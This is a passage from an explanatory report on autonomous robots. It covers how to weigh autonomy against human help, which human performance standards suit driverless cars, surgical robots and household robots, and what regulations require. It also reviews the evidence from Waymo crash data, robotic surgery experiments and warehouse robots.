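The factor also treats autonomy as all or nothing. The race had only two categories, and robots in both had to keep their own balance, so the difference was mainly in who chose the path. Autonomous robots had human help too. Organisers offered to help teams map the course beforehand, and judges recorded any battery swaps.

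Multiplying times also has the odd effect of penalising slower robots more for the same kind of help. The factor added less than 10 minutes to the Honor robot's time, but a remote-controlled robot that took 2 hours and 40 minutes, about the winning time in 2025, would have had 32 minutes added. The larger penalty makes sense if the factor is meant to account for human labour, because the slower robot's operator would have worked for longer. It makes less sense if the factor represents the difficulty of navigating without help.

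For paid work, an employer could use costs to calculate an exchange rate between autonomy and speed. Suppose a robot costs $10 an hour to run and an operator costs $20. If the operator has to steer one robot continuously, each hour of the robot's work costs $30. An autonomous robot could then take up to three times as long without costing more, so the fair factor would be 3. If the assisted robot needed only a tenth of the operator's attention, each hour of its work would cost $12, and the factor would be 1.2.

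In general, the factor is 1 plus the product of the robot's attention demand and the ratio of the operator's hourly cost to the robot's. It would fall if wages fell or robots became more expensive, even if the robots' autonomy stayed the same. It also leaves out anything an employer values besides cost. A hospital might pay extra for a robot that works without a remote stranger looking through its cameras. A bomb disposal team might prefer a remote-controlled robot even if an autonomous one were faster.

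## How well an autonomous robot should perform compared with a person

A household robot can clear the table without help and still do it badly, for example by breaking one bottle in three. Deciding how well it should perform requires a standard. For driverless cars, several sets of rules use a careful and competent human driver. Other possible standards include the average person, the best expert, and a fixed limit on failures that makes no reference to people.

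### Whether performing well is part of being autonomous

Some definitions make good performance part of autonomy. ISO's note on degrees of autonomy counts "quality of decision making", so the household robot would become more autonomous if it learned to break fewer bottles, even if it needed as much help as before. However, "quality" could also refer to how difficult the decisions are, and the note doesn't make clear which meaning ISO intends.

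The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, includes safety in its definition of "autonomous mobile machinery". Such a machine has an autonomous mode in which all its essential safety functions "are ensured" without an operator's permanent involvement. bidt objects that, under this definition, a machine would stop being autonomous if any of these functions were no longer guaranteed. bidt argues that it would be more intuitive for the machine to lose only the label "safe".

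This objection is convincing. If a robot tractor's obstacle sensor fails and the tractor keeps ploughing with nobody on board, its autonomy is a large part of the danger. A manufacturer might also escape the rules for autonomous machinery by building a machine too unsafe to fit the definition. A defender of the regulation could reply that the clause describes who looks after safety, not how well. On that reading, the tractor is still autonomous because no operator is meant to watch for obstacles, and the broken sensor means it violates the rules.

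Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes between whether a vehicle is autonomous and how well it drives. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles under the Act, explains that a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously and to do so "safely and legally". A car that can travel autonomously could still fail the second condition.

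A robot that broke every bottle would arguably lack the ability that ISO's definition of autonomy requires, so performance has some bearing on autonomy. Above some minimum, though, reporting the two separately is clearer. Suppose one robot works for a month without help and breaks one bottle in three, while another asks for help every evening and breaks one in a thousand. A combined score might rate them equally, even though most households would readily choose the second.

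Buyers need both figures because a company can often improve one by making the other worse. A robot that stops asking for help when it is unsure will need fewer interventions but break more bottles.

### The average person and the careful person

The average person is the most obvious standard. If a robot takes over work from people in general and does it better than they do on average, the work as a whole improves.

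On the roads, however, the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose careful drivers cover 90% of the miles in a town and have 2 crashes per million miles, while impaired or distracted drivers cover the other 10% and have 22. The average is 4. A robotaxi with 3 crashes per million miles is 25% safer than the average but 50% more dangerous than the driving that makes up most of the town's traffic. Its effect depends on whose driving it replaces:

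| Driving that the robotaxi replaces | Crashes per million miles before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, in proportion | 4 | 3 |
| Only impaired or distracted drivers' | 22 | 3 |
| Only careful drivers' | 2 | 3 |

If careful people are the first to switch, a robotaxi that beats the average will cause more crashes.

A "careful and competent" standard avoids this by leaving the worst driving out of the comparison. In the example, the robotaxi would have to reach 2 crashes per million miles. The standard is also familiar. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes it as the legal benchmark for human driving.

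The standard's exact requirements are unclear, though. In 2025 the Department for Transport asked for evidence on how to set a safety standard and received 80 responses. A few respondents argued that "careful and competent" isn't an objective measure and that court decisions on careless and dangerous driving don't supply one. For systems that keep a car in its lane, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, defines a careful and competent driver more concretely, as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

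International regulators have been discussing the same problem. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the UK proposed guidance in May 2026 under which manufacturers would explain how they had applied the standard. Manufacturers could use different approaches, including comparison with a reference driver and assessment of behaviour.

A reference driver is a hypothetical driver with specified traits, such as a particular reaction time. One suggestion to the Department for Transport was that automated vehicles should react in less than 1.6 seconds, which courts reportedly regard as a reasonable time for a human driver to notice a hazard and respond. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 21 metres in that time. A robotaxi that responded in half a second would travel about 7 metres before braking, so it could avoid some crashes that the reference driver couldn't.

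With a behaviour-based approach, an examiner might instead check whether the taxi slows down beside a school at closing time, as a careful driver would. The two approaches can give different results. A robotaxi with very fast reactions might pass the school at 30 miles per hour and still be able to stop in time for a child, so it would do well against the reference driver but badly with the examiner because it didn't slow down.

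A robot could also behave like a careful person in every test and still make mistakes that no careful person would. Some respondents pointed out that automated vehicles may vary less than people do and so be consistently wrong in certain situations. A driver who misreads a temporary road sign may cause one crash, but if a fleet's software misreads it, every car in the fleet may make the same mistake until engineers correct it.

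### The best expert

Some people think a careful person is too low a standard for a machine. Robots don't get tired, and some have sensors that work in the dark. A company whose software matched the best driver in the country could copy it to every car at little cost. Respondents to the Department for Transport also mentioned rail and aviation, where people expect much greater safety than on the roads. Some thought that matching human drivers would mean accepting the current number of deaths.

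The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform in Britain, considered in their review of automated vehicles whether a vehicle should be as safe as a human driver who never causes a crash through their own fault. Few real drivers could meet that standard over a lifetime, so it describes an ideal driver.

An expert standard can exclude a robot that would help patients. Suppose the best surgeon in a country has complications in 1% of operations, the surgeons at a small hospital in 4%, and a surgical robot in 2%. The robot would fail the expert standard. Since the best surgeon can't treat everyone, the hospital's patients would still be treated by its own surgeons, who have twice the robot's complication rate.

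Industry respondents also raised practical objections. They said nobody had defined a measurable standard above "careful and competent", and some expected a higher standard to raise costs and delay deployment. One respondent worried that very cautious automated cars might provoke people stuck behind them to drive aggressively. These objections are better reasons to delay requiring expert performance than to never require it. Some respondents suggested reviewing the standard regularly as the technology improves, which would allow regulators to start with "careful and competent" and raise the standard later.

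### Less harm across society

Another approach compares total harm with and without the robots. In 2017 Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving said that licensing automated systems was justifiable only if they promised to reduce harm compared with human driving, which it called "a positive balance of risks". This standard measures what people ultimately care about. It can permit a robotaxi that sometimes crashes in ways a person never would, if it prevents more crashes than it causes.

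It is hard to work out what would have happened without the robots. If robotaxis have half the crash rate of human drivers but cheap rides double the miles people travel by car, the number of crashes stays the same. If the new passengers would otherwise have taken the bus, which is much safer than a car, the total could rise. A company can measure its own crashes per mile, but it can't easily find out how its customers would have travelled without it.

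A regulator also has to choose the period over which to measure harm, because a robot may cause extra harm in its first year and prevent far more in its tenth.

### A fixed limit on failures

Safety standards for industrial robots mostly set requirements that don't depend on human performance. ISO 10218:2025, for example, covers the robots in its first part and their installation and use in its second. It requires the functions that protect people, such as an emergency stop, to work with a specified reliability. Engineers commonly use performance level d for these functions, which means the probability of a dangerous failure must be below one in a million per hour. A million hours is about 114 years of non-stop operation.

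Where people may come into contact with a robot, limits also apply to force and pressure, and these differ between parts of the body. An earlier ISO specification, largely absorbed into the 2025 edition, lists limits of 140 newtons for a robot pressing against a hand and 65 for the face. An engineer can measure these forces before anyone starts work, without collecting years of accident records.

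Fixed limits suit factories because engineers can fence a robot off, slow it down or have it stop when someone approaches. Stopping is usually safe there, though it slows production. A robotaxi must share the road with people and can be dangerous when it stops, so its designers can't remove the risk in the same way. ISO 10218 also covers little about the quality of a robot's work, so an arm that reliably stops whenever a person comes near could meet the standard even if it spoils half its welds.

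Any particular number is also hard to justify. Even with a limit of one failure per million hours, a thousand robots running non-stop could have nearly nine failures a year, and a hundred thousand could have almost nine hundred. Most of these would hurt nobody, because a person also has to be in the way, but the total still rises with the number of robots. But if people doing the same job cause more harm than the limit allows, enforcing it on robots could keep the more dangerous human workers in place.

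Some fixed limits are implicit comparisons with people. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, suggests an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, or one per 300 million kilometres for a taxi averaging 30 kilometres per hour. Officials based this limit on accident data for cars, lorries, buses and coaches in the EU, nearly all of which had human drivers.

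### A person with machine help

Comparing a robot with an unaided person can make the robot look better than it should, because many people already work with a machine's help. Suppose automatic emergency braking reduces a careful driver's crashes from 2 per million miles to 1.5. A robotaxi with 1.8 crashes per million miles would be safer than the driver alone but more dangerous than the same driver with automatic braking. A city that wanted fewer crashes might do better to pay for automatic braking than for robotaxis.

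The right comparison depends on what the robot will replace. A taxi company deciding between robotaxis and new cars with drivers should compare the robotaxis with drivers who have the latest safety features. For a family giving up a 15-year-old car, a driver without those features is a more accurate comparison. A legal standard based on assisted drivers would also change with each new feature, so a car that met the standard when its design began might fall short by the time it was ready.

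Regulation 2022/1426 addresses some of this by requiring manufacturers to consider accident data, careful manual driving and the state of the technology when they set their targets.

### What the law requires of driverless vehicles

By late 2026, lawmakers had mostly settled on the careful and competent driver as the standard for self-driving vehicles, often together with a requirement that the vehicle pose no unreasonable risk.

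| Rules | Standard | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and better road safety overall | Act passed, detailed principles still a draft |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No unreasonable risk, with careful manual driving among the comparisons | In force since 2022 |
| UN regulation on automated driving | No unreasonable risk, and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | Approved in June 2026, not yet in force |
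| German ethics commission's rule | Less harm than human driving | Advice from 2017, not a law |

#### Britain

The British Act became law on 20 May 2024, but the principles that will put its safety standard into effect are unfinished. The consultation on them closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. They were still a draft when MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November (Salisbury, 2026, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*). The Institute of the Motor Industry, a professional body, had complained that the draft sets no competence requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. A car that drove well in its tests might drive badly after someone refitted a sensor at the wrong angle.

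The Act would have allowed a standard higher than that of a careful and competent driver. The Department for Transport proposed equivalence to that driver as the minimum, arguing that a higher standard had no agreed definition, would go beyond the UN's requirements and delay any safety benefits. It expects overall road safety to improve anyway, because careful and competent drivers are safer than average ones.

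The draft lists ten principles, mostly about behaviour. For example, vehicles should obey traffic laws, respond to hazards early, drive predictably and operate only within the limits of their design. A company that compares its vehicles with human drivers should use unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding drivers in similar places. That would prevent a company from meeting the standard by beating a group that included drunk drivers.

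The department rejected a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. One reason was that British trials are too small to produce enough data. A rough calculation supports this. Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. A fleet with no deaths would still need to drive about 600 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Fifty cars driving 100 miles a day each would take more than 300 years to do that. Less serious collisions are much more common, so a trial could compare their rates sooner, but those rates don't necessarily predict deaths.

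Behaviour can be tested before release, which is the main argument for relying on it. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes good behaviour will lead to good results. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the government to monitor the vehicles' performance and publish a report every year.

#### The UN rules

A UN forum approved two sets of rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026. One is a regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, which lets each country decide how to adopt it in national law. The United Nations (2026) issued the formal notice for the regulation under the 1958 agreement on 30 July, giving countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road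 for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month.

Neither Britain's draft principles nor the UN's technical regulation defines the careful driver numerically. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft technical regulation, explains that manufacturers must present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Some requirements sound absolute, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but without numerical thresholds, two regulators could read the same safety case and reach different decisions.

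Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules. American vehicle safety standards have to be specific and objective, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. As of March 2026, the country had no federal regulation on how well an automated vehicle must drive.

### The argument for early release

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, that waiting for nearly perfect automated vehicles could lead to many avoidable deaths. They modelled American road deaths under different policies. One allowed the vehicles onto the roads when they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the others waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. They found no conditions in which waiting saved more lives over the long term, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

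A much simpler example shows why. Suppose human driving kills 1,000 people a year, and automated cars could replace all of it at once. The cars are 10% safer now and will be 90% safer in ten years:

| What happens | Deaths over 12 years |
|---|---|
| The country waits ten years, then switches to cars that are 90% safer | 10,200 |
| It switches now, and the cars become 90% safer after ten years | 9,200 |
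| It switches now, and experience on the road makes them 90% safer after six years | 6,000 |
| It switches now, but a scandal leads to a ban from the sixth year to the end of the twelfth | 11,500 |

Early release saves lives in the second case, with 900 deaths a year instead of 1,000. It saves many more if driving on real roads helps engineers improve the cars faster. The argument could fail, as in the last case, if early crashes turned the public against the technology and delayed the much safer cars that would have followed. It also assumes that someone can tell when a car is 10% safer, which may take an enormous number of miles, as the calculation for Britain shows.

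#### Risk that moves to other people

A fall in total deaths can hide an increase in deaths for one group. Suppose human driving in a city kills 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians a year, and automated driving would kill 30 of each. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half. People in cars would benefit, while pedestrians, who may never have used an automated car, would face more risk.

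Many respondents to the Department for Transport objected to this kind of trade-off. They wanted automated vehicles to improve safety for every group of road users and asked for separate figures for each group. Some doubted whether the vehicles would reliably detect children or people in wheelchairs. The draft British principles now include avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". The German commission likewise said, in its rule on unavoidable crashes, that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

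Even if this reply is right, regulators could still allow cars that are 10% safer overall, as long as no group ends up substantially worse off. In the example, a company might have to keep its cars away from busy shopping streets until they were better at avoiding pedestrians.

#### Negligence in a single crash

A careless driver who runs a red light and injures a cyclist is liable even after 30 years without a crash. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), William Widen and Philip Koopman say they think a company should likewise be liable when its software drives carelessly, even if the software has a good record. As bidt describes the proposal, the law would recognise a "computer driver" and apply the liability rules for human driving as far as possible.

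bidt places the negligence elsewhere, in a company's decision to put a system on the market without being able to justify its claim that the system is dependable enough. The two views could lead to different results. Suppose a company tested its taxis thoroughly and had good reason to trust them, but one ran a red light because of a fault that nobody could have predicted. Under Widen and Koopman's approach, the injured cyclist has a claim because a human driver who did the same would be negligent. Under bidt's, the company may not have been negligent at all.

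Widen and Koopman's approach is fairer to the cyclist, who would otherwise have to investigate years of engineering decisions to get compensation for an ordinary traffic offence. It is also compatible with early release, because statistics can still help a government decide whether to allow the taxis, even though a company's liability depends on how a particular taxi behaved. A company that expected to pay for each negligent act would have a reason to keep improving a fleet that already beat the average.

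### How much safer people want machines to be

People often expect a machine to perform better than a person. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked residents of Tianjin, China, whether they would accept various risks of death from self-driving and human-driven vehicles. They concluded that self-driving vehicles would need to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate both equally.

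Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) proposed two explanations in *How safe is safe enough?*. People tend to distrust algorithms, and most think they drive better than average, so a car that is merely safer than the average driver doesn't seem safe enough to them. The second belief can be correct, since most drivers in the imaginary town with a few very dangerous drivers would be safer than average.

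British evidence is less clear about how much safer is enough. In one consultation described by the Department for Transport, 56% of respondents favoured the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it, but people who answer government consultations aren't a representative sample. The department also commissioned six public workshops, where participants gave the standard moderate support and were more willing to accept it once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. One participant suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and others liked the idea. A survey by DG Cities found that raising safety above the careful driver's level could significantly increase public support.

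These answers can help predict whether people will accept robots, but they don't settle what the standard should be. A survey respondent who demands a fivefold improvement may not have considered the deaths that could occur before robots achieve it. People may also change their minds after a few uneventful rides, or after seeing a serious crash on the news.

### When a worse robot is worth using

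For many jobs, a robot can be worse than a person and still be worth using, because mistakes are cheap and the robot's time costs less. Suppose a warehouse worker picks 100 items an hour for $25 and gets 0.2% of them wrong, while a robot picks only 40 items an hour but costs $6 to run. The cost of correcting a mistake determines how many errors the robot can make before it becomes more expensive than the worker:

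| Cost of each mistake | Worker's total cost per item | Robot's cost per item before mistakes | Highest error rate at which the robot is no more expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.29 | $0.15 | 0.7% |
| $200 | $0.65 | $0.15 | 0.25% |

If a mistake can be fixed by sending another pair of socks, the robot can be less than half as fast as the worker and make more than three times as many errors. If mistakes cost ten times as much, it has to be nearly as accurate as the worker. Speed matters more when orders must ship by a fixed time, although a warehouse might make up for slow robots by buying more of them or running them overnight.

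At home, the owner's time is usually more important than the robot's. Suppose a robot takes two hours to fold ten shirts that its owner could fold in 20 minutes. If it needs five minutes of help and the owner has to refold two shirts at a minute each, it still saves the owner 13 minutes. It would save no time if the owner had to stand beside it throughout. For someone whose arthritis makes folding painful, the realistic alternative may be leaving the shirts unfolded, so even a robot that folds badly could be welcome.

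The owner of a household robot can choose to accept a badly folded shirt, but a visiting child hasn't agreed to the risk of being hurt by an arm that swings too hard. The robot could therefore have a fixed limit on the force it uses around people, as in a factory, while its owner decides how neatly it has to fold clothes.

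## What comparisons of robots and people on the same task show

The strongest evidence that autonomous robots can outperform people comes from driving, and most of it concerns Waymo. Over 271 million miles, the company's robotaxis had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places. In small surgical experiments, robots have done better than surgeons on some measures but worked more slowly. Robots that handle objects have done well on particular jobs, though researchers seldom time them against a worker.

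All these comparisons need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of specified people on the same task under comparable conditions. They also need enough trials to rule out luck.

### How many trials it takes

A robot that loads 100 parts without dropping one may still drop parts occasionally. A robot that drops 3% of parts on average has about a 5% chance of loading 100 without a drop, because 0.97^100 is about 0.048. The perfect record therefore gives 95% confidence only that the drop rate is no higher than about 3%.

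The general formula is (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the failure rate that would produce *n* successes in a row just 5% of the time. When *n* is large, *p* is about 3/*n*. If a person fails once in 1,000 attempts, a robot needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that it is at least as reliable. If it fails once, it needs about 4,700 trials, and if it fails twice, it needs about 6,300.

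Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

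Waymo's cars had driven almost exactly that far by June 2026, but not without a fatal crash. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Waymo wasn't to blame, but crash rates usually count every vehicle involved, so its cars would need to drive more than 275 million miles to pass this test.

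Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, and about 0.2 crashes that cause a serious injury or death. At those rates, human drivers would have had about four injury crashes, and probably no serious ones, over the distance of Tesla's first million miles without a monitor in the car. Even a perfect record over that distance would be almost no evidence about Tesla's rate of serious injuries.

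The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are equally hard and that the robot stays the same. Companies keep updating their cars' software, so a fleet's oldest miles are weaker evidence than its recent ones of how the cars drive now.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its robotaxis and all human drivers in the areas where the robotaxis operate. The figures up to June 2026 cover 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Remote staff could advise the cars, so the results reflect the software and the staff together.

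| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's cars | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo reports. They include crashes that were someone else's fault. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. These intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crash count but treat the human rates as exact. The interval for serious crashes is the widest because Waymo's cars had only three of them.

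Waymo's method comes from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. The researchers take human drivers' crashes from police reports and their mileage from official estimates for the same counties. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.

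People don't report every crash to the police, while Waymo has to report even minor ones to the federal government. To compensate, Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes, which raises the human injury rate by nearly half. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

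The comparison also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has done as well as either driver, but it would seem twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles driven, and those crashes involved 3.3 vehicles.

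#### An independent check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by American insurers. They removed the robots' minor crashes instead of estimating how many human crashes went unreported. To do this, they read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They kept doubtful cases in the count, which made the robots look worse.

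This left 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver. Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Their rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). For crashes with a known, non-fatal injury, it was 81% lower, which is close to Waymo's own result but based on only 14 crashes.

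Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is unreliable because Waymo had only two such crashes there.

The San Francisco result shows how much depends on the human baseline. Waymo's own comparison gives human drivers there 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27:

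| Human injury crashes per million miles | Phoenix | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's baseline | 1.95 | 6.71 |
| Waymo's baseline without the adjustment for unreported crashes | 1.33 | 4.56 |
| Teoh and colleagues' baseline | 1.33 | 1.27 |

Without the adjustment, the two baselines agree in Phoenix but still differ greatly in San Francisco, probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. If Waymo used Teoh and colleagues' San Francisco rate with its own adjustment for unreported crashes, its reduction there would be about 64% instead of 90%.

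Waymo's choice of baseline is probably fairer, since driving is harder downtown than in a suburb. But it relies on a model of how risk varies between streets, so the 90% figure is less certain than the mileage alone would suggest. The reduction is large with either baseline.

#### Criticisms of the human baseline

The most important objection is that Waymo's baseline is the average driver, so beating it can't show that the cars meet the careful and competent standard. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their baseline.

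Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, but only to study how well its cars avoid particular collisions. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive. Waymo also says its crash comparison isn't meant to establish whether its cars are "safe enough", which it decides before release by other methods.

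The age of the cars explains very little of the difference in insurance claims between Waymo's robotaxis and human drivers, even though robotaxis are new and the human average includes old cars without modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an earlier study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving the latest cars. Property damage claims were 88% and 86% lower, respectively.

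Empty cars explain more of the difference in injuries. A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, but 48% of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' comparison had nobody on board. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the size of this effect using crashes from all the US companies that report them. Among crashes that met a minimum severity, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human-driven cars. For driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

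Putting fewer people in danger is a benefit, but a different one from driving better. Injuries per passenger mile would be the most useful figure for someone deciding whether to ride in a robotaxi, but the data don't separate Waymo's miles with passengers from its empty ones.

Some biases work against Waymo. In Teoh and colleagues' study, about 41% of its cars' crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If its cars drive more at night than people do, when human crash rates tend to be higher, comparing them with a human average for the whole day understates how well they perform.

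#### Other robotaxi companies

Other companies publish few or no mileage figures, so outsiders can't calculate comparable crash rates for them. Jang instead compared the mix of crash types. The study used an AI model to classify companies' descriptions of 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, then compared the driverless ones with a national sample of police-reported crashes.

Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, at 23% to 46% of the human share, depending on which crashes Jang included. For single-vehicle crashes, the figure was 19% to 56%. In rear-end collisions, human drivers hit the car in front about as often as they were hit from behind, while driverless cars hit the car in front 0.12 times for every time they were hit from behind (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23).

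Most of these cars were Waymo's. Without Waymo's cars, the rear-end ratio was 0.14, but the interval ran from zero to 0.45. The method also can't show whether a company's cars crash too often, because the mix of crash types would stay the same even if the company had ten times as many crashes of every kind.

### Surgery

#### Sewing a bowel

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews together the two ends of a cut bowel. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) first compared STAR with four surgeons on artificial bowels that moved as if the patient were breathing. Each surgeon did the task with hand-held keyhole instruments and again with a da Vinci, a robot that copies its operator's hand movements.

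| | STAR | Surgeon by hand | Surgeon with da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowels sewn | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Average time | 55 minutes | 51 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Needle corrections per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Variation in stitch spacing | 26% | 45% | 41% |

STAR spaced its stitches more evenly, and uneven spacing can let a bowel leak. It placed 83% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt. But it took about two and a half times as long per stitch as the surgeons using the da Vinci, and much longer overall even though they put more stitches in each bowel.

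STAR also had help from an operator, who chose among the stitch plans it proposed. This corresponds to level 3 on the surgical scale. When the robot misplaced a stitch, the operator adjusted its position and had it try again. Surgeons corrected their own stitches, and Saeidi and colleagues counted a correction each time a surgeon put the needle in and immediately pulled it out. The table therefore compares a robot and its supervisor with a surgeon.

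The team then used STAR on four live pigs and had a surgeon operate by hand on a fifth for comparison. In the pigs, the operator also approved every firing of the needle. STAR placed 57 of 86 stitches correctly at the first attempt (66%), and the surgeon placed 12 of 21 (57%). With so few stitches, that difference could easily be due to chance. STAR took 62 minutes on average, and the surgeon took 26.

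A week later, the researchers tested how much pressure the joined bowels could hold, up to a limit of 1.2 pounds per square inch. The bowel joined by the surgeon reached the limit, as did two of the four joined by STAR, but the other two leaked at 0.23 and 0.12. Saeidi and colleagues concluded that STAR could match expert surgeons on this measure. Five pigs are too few to support that conclusion, and a single operation by a surgeon can't show how much surgeons' results vary.

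#### Clipping and cutting in a gallbladder operation

STAR depended on markers in the tissue and a hand-built planning system. A later robot from some of the same researchers learned from demonstrations. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained software to control a da Vinci during the part of a gallbladder removal in which a surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery. One neural network chose the next step or correction and put it into words, such as an instruction to move the left gripper closer, and another turned the words into movements.

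The robot succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, none of which had been used in its training. The organs were outside the body, so it didn't have to handle breathing or real bleeding. Nobody steered the robot or corrected its movements, but according to the news summary *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, people loaded new clips and changed its tools, as a surgical nurse normally would.

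The robot made mistakes but recovered from them, about six times per operation according to ZME Science. One video on the project's web page for *SRT-H* shows the clip tool reaching for both tubes at once before the planning network corrects it. Counting only finished operations would miss these errors, but counting each one as a failure would ignore that the robot recovered.

The robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though its movements were shorter and smoother. The comparison involved only one surgeon. Both the surgeon and the robot used tools that made the motions without cutting, so that they could work on the same organs. Axel Krieger, who led the research, told the radio programme Science Friday that the team had run the robot slowly so that people could step in if something went wrong. The time difference therefore doesn't show how fast the robot could work.

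Eight successes in eight operations are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%. The robot completed all 17 steps of the procedure each time, or 136 steps in all. Even a robot that got each step right 99% of the time would complete all 17 in only 84% of operations.

#### A live operation in 2026

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, tested a learned system in live animals. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal in four rabbits. They then trained a pair of robot arms on the recordings and used the arms to operate on four other rabbits with an electrical tool that cuts tissue.

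The robot completed three of the four operations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for its success rate. It had more human help than the gallbladder robot. Its software couldn't reliably identify the stage of the operation, so the surgeon pressed a key to switch the robot from grasping to lifting and cutting. Yee and colleagues therefore call this shared autonomy rather than full autonomy.

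In these experiments, the robots did best on consistency and smoothness, which they can achieve partly by working slowly. None of the experiments involved human patients, so they don't show that patients would have fewer complications.

### Handling objects

Evaluations of robots that handle objects need to measure both success rate and speed. A robot that takes 50% longer than a worker on each attempt and succeeds 90% of the time finishes 60% as many items per hour as a worker who never fails. The result also depends on whether evaluators let the robot retry and on how long someone takes to clear up after a failure.

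Amazon's *Stow* (2025) provides one of the more useful comparisons with workers. It describes a robot arm that packs items into crowded fabric shelves. The arm had stowed more than 500,000 items in a working warehouse, enough to reveal quite rare failures, at what Amazon's engineers called human levels of speed and packing density. However, it worked mainly on the overhead shelves, which are harder for people to reach. This is good for the workers' safety, but it means that the people and the robot weren't doing quite the same job.

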